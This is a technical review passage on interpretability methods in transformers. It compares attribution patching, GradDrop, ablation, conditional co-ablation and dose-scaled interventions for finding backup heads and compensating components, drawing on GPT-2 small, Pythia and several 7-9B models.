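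Backups with a sharp threshold may be uncommon. Most of the heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the name-completion circuit respond in proportion to the disturbance. A proportional response lowers the gradient and ablation estimates by the same fraction, so they agree but both underestimate the component's importance.

Multiplication can inflate a gradient-based estimate even without compensation. Edin and colleagues give the example of an attention score, which is the product of a query and a key. Suppose the query is 4X and the key is 5X. When X = 3, the score is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to 0 lowers it by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by X gives an estimate of 360. This is twice the true change because it counts the full 180 once through the query and again through the key.

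Edin and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at such products. This correction is exact only when the replacement value is 0. For example, if the product is 20X² and X drops from 3 to 1, the product falls from 180 to 20, a change of 160. The plain gradient estimates a change of 240 and the halved gradient estimates 120, so the correction turns an overestimate into an underestimate.

### Cancellation between paths

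Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching ranks low even though actual patching finds a large effect. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about the country Barcelona is in, many of these were keys and queries that changed the attention weights considerably. This suggests saturated attention, which they correct for by recomputing the softmax exactly. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all keys and queries, and it accounted for most of the improvement for attention components on this prompt.

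*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that saturation matters only once an attention score has changed by about log(1/α), the change needed to make a small attention weight α large. For a weight of 0.001, that is about 7. In the paper's experiments, replacing a whole internal state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so saturated attention can explain little of that effect.

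The second failure that Kramár and colleagues describe arises from compensation. When a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later components have opposite signs and nearly cancel, a modest error in the indirect part can reduce the estimated total to zero. Suppose that removing a component directly lowers the logit by 1.0 and later layers restore 0.8, so the true effect is a drop of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by 25%, the predicted restoration is the full 1.0 and the component scores 0.

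More generally, let later layers restore a share c of the direct effect, and let the gradient misjudge their response by a fraction e. The relative error in the total effect is then

e · c / (1 − c)

If c is 0.7, as in the middle layers of Chinchilla, a 10% error in the response becomes a 23% error in the score. If c is 0.95, the same error becomes 190%, enough to reverse the score's sign or nearly triple its size. Strong compensation therefore makes the ablation effect small and also makes the gradient a poor estimate of it.

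The remedy, GradDrop, computes the attribution estimate once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then combines the absolute values:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

If a component in the first of four layers has a direct effect of 1.0, and the third and fourth layers each cancel 0.5 of it, the ordinary estimate is 0. Blocking either the first or second layer also gives 0, and blocking either the third or fourth gives 0.5. These four estimates sum to 1.0, and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.33.

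That no longer estimates the effect of patching the component, which is zero in this example. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that patching itself can miss components when later layers compensate, and suggest that GradDrop reduces this problem somewhat. If each later layer responds separately, GradDrop adds the total compensation divided by L − 1 to the ordinary estimate, where L is the number of layers, so it helps less in deeper models. In a 36-layer model, a component with a direct effect of 1.0 and complete compensation would score only 0.03.

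The evidence for cancellation comes from three neurons in Pythia-12B whose attribution estimates had large errors and improved dramatically under GradDrop. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. If the direct and total effects had the same sign, later layers offset 81% and 92% of these neurons' direct effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

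Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt, so GradDrop helps less when attributions are averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single pairs of prompts. For sets of prompts, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

One way to check for components that both fixes miss is to patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. Interactions between components add a small bias to this estimate. In an OR circuit, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, patching A has an effect only when B is patched too, so A's measured effect comes entirely from this bias. If each component joins a subset with probability p, that measured effect is p times the effect of patching both, instead of 0.

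Gong and colleagues tested whether such fixes help find the documented backup heads in GPT-2 small. They measured how often a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 50% is chance. Plain attribution patching reached 65.0%, GradDrop 66.5%, single ablation 60.3%, and the integrated-gradients method of Hanna and colleagues 58.1%. When they instead ranked heads by how much their GradDrop scores changed after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 93.8%. Most of the missing information was therefore about how the model behaves without the name movers, which a better approximation in the intact model could not provide.

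### The response of the rest of the network

Recomputing the softmax corrects only the first operation after a key or query. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how much of the error arises there and how much arises further on. For a change δ in a component, they write the error of the gradient estimate as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component. They compared this curvature with that of the neuron's own activation function. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 across three model families and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the error therefore comes from how later parts of the network respond.

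One correction is to compute the second-order term, either once or in several steps along the path from the old value to the new one. The error reported here is the average over the five components with the largest patching effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For the name task in GPT-2 small, it fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with one step and to 3.0% with five. In Pythia-410M, it rose from 22.3% to 47.5% with one step but fell to 18.0% with five.

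The corrections helped much less on prompts about facts. In Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error from 68.7% to 64.4%, and computing integrated gradients separately for each head gave an error of 63.9%. An integral along one head's path should converge on the patching result, so an error this large after ten integration steps suggests either very abrupt changes along the path or some mismatch between the two measurements.

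Gradients can miss a component that patching finds. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, an early head in the name-completion circuit, ranks 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the second-order term moves it up to 12th.

The correction brings gradient scores closer to single patching scores, so it also misses any importance that compensation hides from patching. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the second derivative is zero, so both components still score 0. For the backup with a threshold, the second derivative at x = 1.2 is also zero, so one step leaves the estimate at 1.2. Five steps would give 0.24, close to the ablation score of 0.2.

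Normalization seems to contribute little to the gap between gradients and patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 small with a version retrained to work without normalization layers. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the version without them. Normalization could still lower both scores, because the comparison measures only the difference between them.

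The accuracy of gradient estimates also varies between models, and some estimates have the wrong sign. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with patching effects. In π0.5, one type of altered instruction had a negative effect under patching, but attribution patching predicted that it would have the largest positive effect. For the other types, attribution patching increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a negative correlation between attribution patching and measured patching effects at convergence, when the gradients carry little signal.

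### A test on sorting and reversal

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) concludes that gradients systematically overvalue components in early layers and undervalue those in late ones. Ye trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. For each of the 20 components (heads and MLP layers), Ye compared the size of the gradient with the loss of accuracy after a mean ablation. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 across nine training runs for reversal and 0.27 across ten for sorting, with one sorting run at −0.18.

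Ye uses the term "Gradient Bloats" for components that rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" for those with the opposite mismatch. On the sorting task, Bloats were most common in the second layer and Heroes in the last. Removing one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a model's Bloats at once lowered it by 43.8.

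Ye measured the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights, which indicates how much the loss would change if training adjusted them. This measure is not an attribution score; it has no sign and does not include the difference between the component's output and a replacement value. Suppose a component multiplies its input u by a weight w, and the loss has slope g with respect to the result. The weight gradient is u · g, while gradient times output is w · u · g. If one component has u = 10 and w = 0.1, and another has u = 0.1 and w = 10, both output 1, but for the same g their weight gradients differ by a factor of 100. Ye's result is evidence about a common rule for deciding which components to delete from a network, but only indirect evidence about attribution patching.

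This comparison treats single ablation as the standard, but compensation biases single ablation. Ye's joint removals show that the Bloats matter for sorting. Deleting the top two caused an average loss of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the top two Heroes, although both figures varied greatly between runs. Judged by joint effects, the gradient's high ranking of the Bloats was more accurate than the low ranking from single ablation. The reversal results fit Ye's reading better, with losses of 36.4 points for two Heroes and 10.1 for two Bloats. But components are classed as Heroes partly because ablating them does a lot of damage, so this test partly repeats the selection.

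Ye reports that joint removal does 14 times as much damage as the individual results predict. This ratio is the joint loss of 43.8 points divided by 3.1, the average loss from removing one Bloat, so 14 independent components would also give a ratio of 14. The joint loss should instead be compared with the sum of the single losses. Ye counts 35 Bloats among the attention heads over the ten sorting runs, or 3.5 per run, so the single losses add up to about 11 points. The joint loss is then about four times the sum, and less if some MLP layers were also Bloats. In one run, the joint loss was only 14 points, less than twice the average single loss of 9.

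A fourfold excess still indicates redundancy, but the metric could produce some of it without any component changing its behaviour. Ye counts an answer as correct only if every number in the list is right. Suppose the right number leads by 3 logits and each of two heads adds 2 to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays correct, while removing both makes it wrong. Accuracy saturates in the logits, just as min(1, x₁ + x₂) does in its inputs, so measuring the logits instead would show how much the other components compensated.

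## Experiments that remove several components together

Ye compared the damage from removing several components at once with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The difference is the interaction between the components. Researchers cannot detect interactions by removing one component at a time, so they have begun to measure them directly, mostly in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small, where they already know of several backup heads.

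### Interactions

Let E(A) be the effect of removing component A, meaning the intact model's output minus its output without A. Let E(A, B) be the effect of removing A and B together. The interaction between them is

I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

In the OR circuit, both single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is 1. In an AND circuit, which needs both components, the single effects and the joint effect are all 1, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Two components whose contributions to the output add have an interaction of 0.

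Subtracting E(B) from E(A, B) gives the effect of removing A once B is gone, so the interaction is the amount by which A's effect grows when B is removed. A positive interaction means the single effects add up to less than the effect of removing both components, and a negative one means their sum includes some of the same damage twice.

Both positive and negative interactions occur in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. Removing MLP layer 1 lowered this preference by 0.374 logits, removing layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction was therefore 0.216, about a fifth of the joint effect. For layers 0 and 1, the interaction was −0.286. We would expect a negative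 interaction if layer 1 relies on layer 0, because removing layer 0 would already disrupt part of what layer 1 does.

For a larger set of components M, the joint effect is a sum with one term for every nonempty subset T of M:

E(M) = Σ I(T)

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · E(R)

The second sum runs over every nonempty subset R of T, and |T| is the number of components in T. For a single component, I is its own effect. Pairwise interactions can miss redundancy. If any one of three components can produce the output, all the single effects and pairwise interactions are 0, and the three-way interaction is 1. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so the three name movers and eight backups have 2,047. Ablating each head alone measures 11 of them.

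### OR gates and AND gates in circuits

Measuring every term is impractical, but a second kind of intervention can reveal some of the redundancy without joint removals. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify the connections in a circuit by comparing noising, which corrupts parts of an intact run, with denoising, which restores parts of a corrupted run. They treat each receiving component as one of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate receives a separate contribution from each input.

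Noising one input to an OR gate doesn't change the output, because the other input keeps the gate on, so noising misses these inputs. Denoising misses the inputs to an AND gate, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted and the gate off. Both procedures detect the inputs to an ADDER gate.

The search method also affects how many of an OR gate's inputs end up in the circuit. A greedy search tests connections in sequence and leaves the ones it rejects corrupted. Corrupting the first input changes nothing, so the search rejects it. Corrupting the second input then makes the gate fail, so the search keeps that input. The resulting circuit contains one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of the search. A gradient score computed on the intact run is zero for both inputs, so a circuit chosen by that score omits both.

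A circuit can therefore pass one common test while failing another. To perform the task by itself, a circuit must include every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. For its removal to destroy the behaviour, it must include every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. Chen and colleagues call this second property completeness, which is a simpler requirement than Wang and colleagues' subset-by-subset comparison.

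Their remedy is to run both noising and denoising. They label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. They tested this in GPT-2 small on name completion, the year task and a pronoun agreement task, with three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for gradient scores.

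The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. One of the methods learns which connections to keep. When it was used to find circuits of 5,000 connections on the name task, two noising circuits differed in about 510 more connections than two combined circuits did. This fits the account of OR gates, since an arbitrary choice between interchangeable inputs would vary from run to run. In the name task, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, and the AND gates joined heads with different functions.

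The labels are less reliable. If the noising circuit is larger than the denoising one, some ADDER inputs appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by giving both circuits the same number of connections. Even so, on the same model, the greedy method produced nearly equal numbers of the three types, while the learned method produced far more ADDER connections. They also checked the labels by removing connections, and removing one OR input had little effect. But a connection is labeled OR partly because noising it had no large effect, so this check partly repeats the test used to assign the label. The combined circuits were also no better than noising circuits at performing the tasks on their own, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

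### The interaction inside a patching score

Noising and denoising make the same change to a component against two different backgrounds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to show that an ordinary patching score already contains an interaction. Let m be a component's output on the original prompt and m̃ its output on the contrasting prompt. Let r and r̃ be everything else in the residual stream at that point on the two prompts. Combining them gives four possible runs, with outputs Y(r, m), Y(r, m̃), Y(r̃, m) and Y(r̃, m̃). Then

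noising effect = Y(r, m) − Y(r, m̃)

denoising effect = Y(r̃, m) − Y(r̃, m̃)

INT = Y(r, m) − Y(r, m̃) − Y(r̃, m) + Y(r̃, m̃)

so that

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

In causal mediation analysis, the noising effect is called the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect. INT measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For an input to an OR gate, noising gives 0 and denoising gives 1, so INT is −1, while for an input to an AND gate it is +1. These signs are the reverse of those for I(A, B), because INT subtracts the effect on the altered background from the effect on the intact one.

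INT is zero if the later layers respond to the component and to the rest of the stream separately and add the two responses. Otherwise its size is at most

|INT| ≤ ‖m − m̃‖ · ‖r − r̃‖ · K

where K is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the region between the four runs. Softmax, normalization and the neurons' activation functions all add curvature, so INT is rarely exactly zero in a transformer. The bound shrinks as the two prompts become more alike.

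The team measured INT on 1,000 name-completion prompts, each paired with a prompt that follows the same template and mentions three different names. The table gives the average effects in logits for some heads, with each head's rank among the model's 144 heads in brackets.

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 (12th) | 2.575 (1st) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 (142nd) | 1.085 (2nd) |
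| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 (20th) | 0.481 (4th) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 (1st) | −0.021 (133rd) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 (2nd) | 0.020 (19th) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.451 (7th) | 0.001 (62nd) |

For head 9.9, an INT of −2.281 cancels almost nine-tenths of the denoising effect in the noising score. Head 9.6 fares even worse under noising. It is one of the main heads that copy the name, but noising ranks it third from last, among the heads that oppose the right answer. For heads 8.6 and 5.5, INT makes up almost all of the noising score.

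Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe scores of the latter kind as artificially inflated, but they are inflated only if denoising is the standard. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 are part of a chain of components, and the answer gets worse when either is missing. The denoising effect is "pure" in that it excludes the rest of the input change, but it is still the effect of one component against one particular background, and the contrasting prompt is no more correct as a background than the original.

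### Why the obvious remedies fail

Ranking heads by denoising alone moves seven of the eight documented backup heads into the top 26, the size of the published circuit. But it pushes out most of the heads that detect the repeated name. The contrasting prompt repeats no name, so restoring only one of these heads there provides too little of the input that later heads depend on.

INT is smaller when the contrasting prompt is closer to the original. When the contrasting prompt only swaps the two names, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores is 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the three-name prompts. But the swapped prompt also repeats a name, so the heads that detect repetition behave similarly on both prompts and drop out of both rankings.

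Researchers can also treat a group of heads as one component. Interactions within the group then no longer distort the estimate, but interactions between the group and other components still do. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. Even with these two well-chosen groups, the interaction is 0.72, more than half the joint effect. Researchers also have to know the groups beforehand, and they know them in this circuit only because Wang and colleagues removed heads in combination.

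Testing pairs can miss backups that respond to the loss of several heads. The interaction between backup head 11.2 and name mover 9.9 is only 0.008, but between 11.2 and all three name movers it is 0.596. In the intact model, head 11.2 favours the subject's name and has an effect of −0.359. Adding the interaction of 0.596 gives its effect once the three name movers are removed, 0.237, so the head changes from harmful to helpful. Testing every set of heads would find all such cases, but the 144 heads of this small model form more than 10⁴³ sets.

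INT does not identify the backups either. Head 10.10 has a clearly negative INT, but its effect hardly changes when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 has an INT of almost zero, but its effect grows more than any other documented backup's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using INT as a warning that a component's score depends on the state of other components, but further removals are needed to find out which ones.

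### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues make the search manageable by fixing one side of the interaction. In their method, conditional co-ablation, the researcher supplies a first set S of components, such as the three name movers. The method then looks for components whose removal matters more once S is gone. For each candidate u,

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

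An effect here is the list of changes in the logits of all vocabulary tokens. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that adds the same amount to every logit has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer to each prompt. With 141 candidate heads, it takes 283 ablated runs of the prompt set: one for each candidate alone, one for S, and one for each candidate together with S.

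These runs capture interactions of every order at once. If S contains two components, s and t, the change in u's effect when S is removed is

I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

The method measures this total without computing the three terms separately, although terms with opposite signs can cancel.

The claim that scores from the intact model cannot find a perfectly idle backup rests on a short construction. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is gone. Let b be the activity of a backup and n the activity of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1. The output contains the term

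q + (1 − q)b

and n does not appear in it at all. While q is 1, the term equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the slope with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. Ablating n changes nothing either, and its slope is also 0. The two components have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect, so any score built from those three quantities must treat them alike. Once S is gone, the term equals b, and ablating b removes it entirely while ablating n still does nothing.

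The term expands to q + b − qb, the formula for the OR circuit. The proof therefore does not rule out denoising, which starts from a different run and can find both inputs to an OR gate. It also does not rule out measures that relate a candidate to the first set. One such measure is the correlation, in the intact model, between the strength of a head's output and the strength of the name movers' outputs. It ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time.

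Conditional co-ablation does so 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GradDrop, the best attribution method on the intact model. Measuring effects only after the name movers are removed gives 75.8%, so most of the improvement over that figure comes from subtracting the importance that heads already had. The method does less well at the top of the list, where four of the eight documented backups appear in the first eight places and about six in the first twenty.

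One reason may be that the score squares each effect before subtracting. An effect that rises from 1.0 to 1.1 therefore scores 0.21, while one that rises from 0 to 0.4 scores only 0.16, although the second looks much more like a backup becoming active. Dividing the squared effects instead of subtracting them raises the figure to 98.4% and ranks all eight backups in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues still subtract, partly because division is unstable when the intact effect is near zero.

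### Testing what the method has found

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to make the same backups stand out. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they did, how far they shifted the output, and their depth in the model. With these sets as S, the method ranked documented backups above other heads only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The result therefore depends on which heads the researcher removes, not just on how much damage removing them does.

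The list of backups came from an experiment that removed the name movers, so it could favour a method that does the same. The team therefore made a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it, then labelled those with small direct effects as idle. This gave five heads, three of them on the original list. The method ranked these above other heads 98.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for single ablation.

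To test whether the selected heads compensate for the loss of the name movers, the team removed the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that they could not respond. Freezing these heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random sets of eight heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

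This shows that the selected heads' responses matter, but the test is not specific to backups. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by GradDrop caused a drop of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup, so much of the compensation must involve heads other than the documented backups. In another test, the team removed the name movers together with eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for heads selected by conditional co-ablation, not much better than the 1.24 for random heads.

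Results beyond this circuit are weaker. The team repeated the freezing test one head at a time, using four different first sets and three forms of prompt for each, and compared each head's growth score with the compensation it carried. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, so the growth score is a poor guide to individual heads. The correlation was 0.204 for name movers and 0.030 for heads that detect duplicate tokens.

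They also tried the method on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed four induction heads from each model, along with ten more heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four induction heads and ten random heads. But single ablation chose a more damaging set in three of the eight models, and GradDrop did slightly better on average across model families. More damage is also only indirect evidence that the chosen heads are backups, because removing heads that were important all along does damage too.

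The researcher must also give the method a first set of heads, and Gong and colleagues treat finding that set as a separate problem. The set was already known for name completion, but in a new circuit, a researcher who picked it by ablating heads one at a time could easily leave out a head like 9.6. A partial set can be enough, since a single name mover still gave 94%, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the figure to 74%.

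### Is a low score wrong if a substitute stands ready?

All these methods assume that a component with a small effect can still be important. One could object that if the model does just as well without a head, the head's low score is correct. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem using firing squads, an example that Edin and colleagues borrow from Judea Pearl. In the version that *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalizes, two riflemen shoot because their captain signals. If a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, the captain's signal caused the death and neither shot did.

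Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that researchers rely on this simple test whenever they judge a component by ablating it. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who works on causality, has proposed a more permissive test, in which the researcher may hold some other variables at their actual values and then ask whether the outcome depends on the candidate. Neither rifleman's shot is a cause by itself under this test, because the other rifleman, held at his actual value, still shoots. The two shots together are a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if neither rifleman had shot.

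Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition, proposed in *Causes and Explanations*, is less strict. According to *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs* (2016), it counts each shot as a cause, because each would have made the difference if the other rifleman had held fire. So even theories designed for such cases disagree about whether to credit each shot individually.

Now suppose the second rifleman shoots only if the first one misses. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as two routes that could each have produced the outcome, where one operates and the other is prevented from operating. If we remove the first shot, the prisoner still dies. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second rifleman didn't shoot, whether the prisoner dies depends on the first shot. Halpern's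 test therefore counts the first shot as a cause, but not the second rifleman's readiness to shoot.

Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption and expects ablation to find the first component but miss the substitute. The ranking of head 9.6 shows that ablation can miss the first component too. Redundant positions inside an attention head are closer to the case of the simultaneous shots. The formula q + b − qb fits both cases, so a researcher cannot tell them apart using only the output and has to look at what the second component does while the first is present.

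In GPT-2 small, the answer is mixed. The backups' direct effects add up to 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are gone, so they were contributing less than they could but were not silent. (Ahmad and colleagues interpret such changes as the release of an opposition that was active all along.)

Researchers already run an experiment that corresponds to Halpern's test, in which they remove the name movers and freeze the backups at their actual values. Measuring the direct effect goes further by holding every other component fixed. Gong and colleagues measured enough of these quantities to compare them on the same prompts, where the intact model's logit difference is 2.57.

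| Question about the three name movers | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|
| What is lost if they are removed and everything else can respond? | 0.28 |
| What is lost if the eight documented backups cannot respond? | 0.85 |
| What do they write directly to the answer? | 2.52 |
| What is lost if the backups are removed as well? | 1.30 |

Each of these figures correctly measures something different. For someone deciding whether to delete only the name movers, 0.28 is the right number, and it should be low because the backups would substitute for them. It is the wrong number for explaining how the intact model arrived at "Mary", because the backups contributed little to that answer. Single effects are therefore useful for predicting what a deletion will do, but the direct effect or a freezing test comes closer to explaining what the intact model did.

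The joint effect is a third measure, of what the model can no longer do when a whole set of components is missing. Individual scores are an unreliable guide to it, even if each is correct. The scores of the eleven heads add up to 0.67, about half the effect of removing them all together. Someone who deleted heads one by one because each looked unimportant would underestimate the combined effect in the same way.

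Even if scores for single components find most of what matters, Mueller argues that they could systematically miss certain kinds of information, because models may encode some kinds more redundantly than others. He also acknowledges that many components add to an effect without being fully redundant, so each has a measurable share. How much the scores miss therefore depends on the behaviour under study.

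The answers also depend on what counts as one component. Halpern and Pearl evaluate every causal claim relative to a chosen model of the situation, and regard this as an advantage of their definition. If a researcher treats the name movers and their backups as a single unit, removing that unit lowers the logit difference by 1.30, and the disagreement over how to divide credit between them disappears. About half of the logit difference remains, so other components must also contribute to it.

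## Experiments that vary the size of the intervention

Joint removals show that components can substitute for each other, but not how a substitute responds when a component is only partly removed. Like single ablations, they compare only two states of the model. Suppose a later head adds 0.1 to a logit in the intact model and 0.5 when an earlier component is removed. With half of the earlier component's output removed, the head will add 0.3 if it responds in proportion to the amount removed, but still only 0.1 if it doesn't respond until most of the output is gone. Both patterns fit the two original measurements, so distinguishing them requires an intervention of intermediate size.

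Gong and colleagues ran a simple version of this test in GPT-2 small by removing the output of the name movers a quarter at a time. At each step they measured how much further the logit difference fell when they also ablated a documented backup head. This extra drop rose from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, as we would expect if the backup's response were proportional to the amount removed. When they ablated randomly chosen heads for comparison, the extra drop decreased slightly over the same steps.

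The logit difference fell less evenly, by 0.081 over the first quarter of the removal and by 0.041 over the last. Extrapolating linearly from the first quarter, which is roughly what a gradient does, predicts a total drop of 0.324, but the actual drop was 0.226. Both figures are far below the name movers' direct effect of about 2.5.

### A scale for the dose

Ahmad and colleagues built a more general scale for the size of an intervention, which they call the dose. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in its final attribute. The verdict margin is the average logit of the right answer's tokens (such as "True" and "true") minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. They used only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly,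 which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

In each model, they found one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict, and called them the core. Giving the core the value it takes on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin. To apply smaller or larger changes, they set the core to

value = (a + a′)/2 + λ · (a − a′)/2

where a is the core's value on the current statement, a′ is its value on the partner, and λ is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the core intact. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two values, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. A dose of −1 inverts it. If a is 3 and a′ is 1, the formula gives 2 + λ, so the core's value is 3, 2 or 1 at these three doses.

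The team then measured what later parts of the model contribute at each dose. They worked with units they call directions, most of them single neurons and the rest parts of an attention head's or MLP layer's output. The measurement nests one intervention inside another:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, and record the later direction's activation.
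3. Run the first statement again with the core still at dose λ, but give the later direction the activation from step 2.

The direction's contribution E is the margin in step 1 minus the margin in step 3. A positive E means the direction supports the right verdict. Because the core has the same value in steps 1 and 3, its own effect on the margin cancels out.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

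E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is the direction's contribution at dose 0. At that dose the core has the same value on both statements, so any remaining difference must reach the direction by another route. The slope γ is the direction's response to the core. A counterweight is a direction with a negative slope, and a relay is one with a positive slope.

### One neuron in Gemma

The clearest case is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, which raises the logits of words like "wrong". The fitted line for the summed contributions on true and false statements is roughly E = −0.44 − 1.45λ.

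| Dose | Measured contribution | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| −1 | +1.09 | +1.02 |
| −3 | +3.26 | +3.93 |
| −5 | +3.77 | +6.84 |
| −7 | +3.94 | +9.75 |

The neuron opposes the core at both ends of the scale. In the intact model, this pushes against the right verdict. At negative doses the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so opposing it favours the right one, by 3.94 logits at dose −7. This change of sign could be mistaken for a backup taking over. At dose 0, where the core's signal is removed but not reversed, the line gives −0.44 logits. Removing the signal therefore ends most of the neuron's push against the right verdict but does not make the neuron favour it.

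The +3.94 figure also depends on an extreme intervention, dose −7, which reverses the core's signal and makes it seven times as strong as normal. From dose −3 onwards, the model gives the wrong verdict on average. Within the natural range, the neuron reaches at most +1.09, where it restores 17% of the margin that the swap removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. The best example in Llama-3 moves only from −0.10 to +0.25 over the whole scale, where the intact margin is 7.8.

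### How well the line fits

The core could reach 81 of the directions the team had selected. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The team fitted the lines at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested them on new runs at doses +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have fit them well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the response is smooth and nearly linear within the natural range. Beyond that range, the response levels off for most directions, as it does for the Gemma neuron.

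Averaging weakens the evidence against abrupt switching. Each point on a line is a mean over hundreds of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, and those doses were spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average would still be a straight line. The same caution applies to the backup heads' steady rise in the test by Gong and colleagues.

The slopes seem to reflect how the model is built. For each direction, the team measured how closely its input weights align with the vector that the core writes to the residual stream. Better-aligned directions tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But alignment predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, and it cannot predict the slope's sign. The responses were similar before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create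 them.

The 52 to 16 split may not generalize. The team chose directions whose weights raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity, and tested them on one task at one token position. Counterweights may be rarer or more common among directions whose weights don't affect a recognizable group of words.

Other experiments suggest that the output does not generally change linearly with the size of the intervention. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved the whole residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed over long stretches and then shifted abruptly. These shifts became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. Linear responses to changing one or two later neurons can be consistent with this result, because those interventions are much smaller. Within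 a flat stretch, gradients are close to zero, and removing a single component may change the residual stream too little to reach the point where the output shifts.

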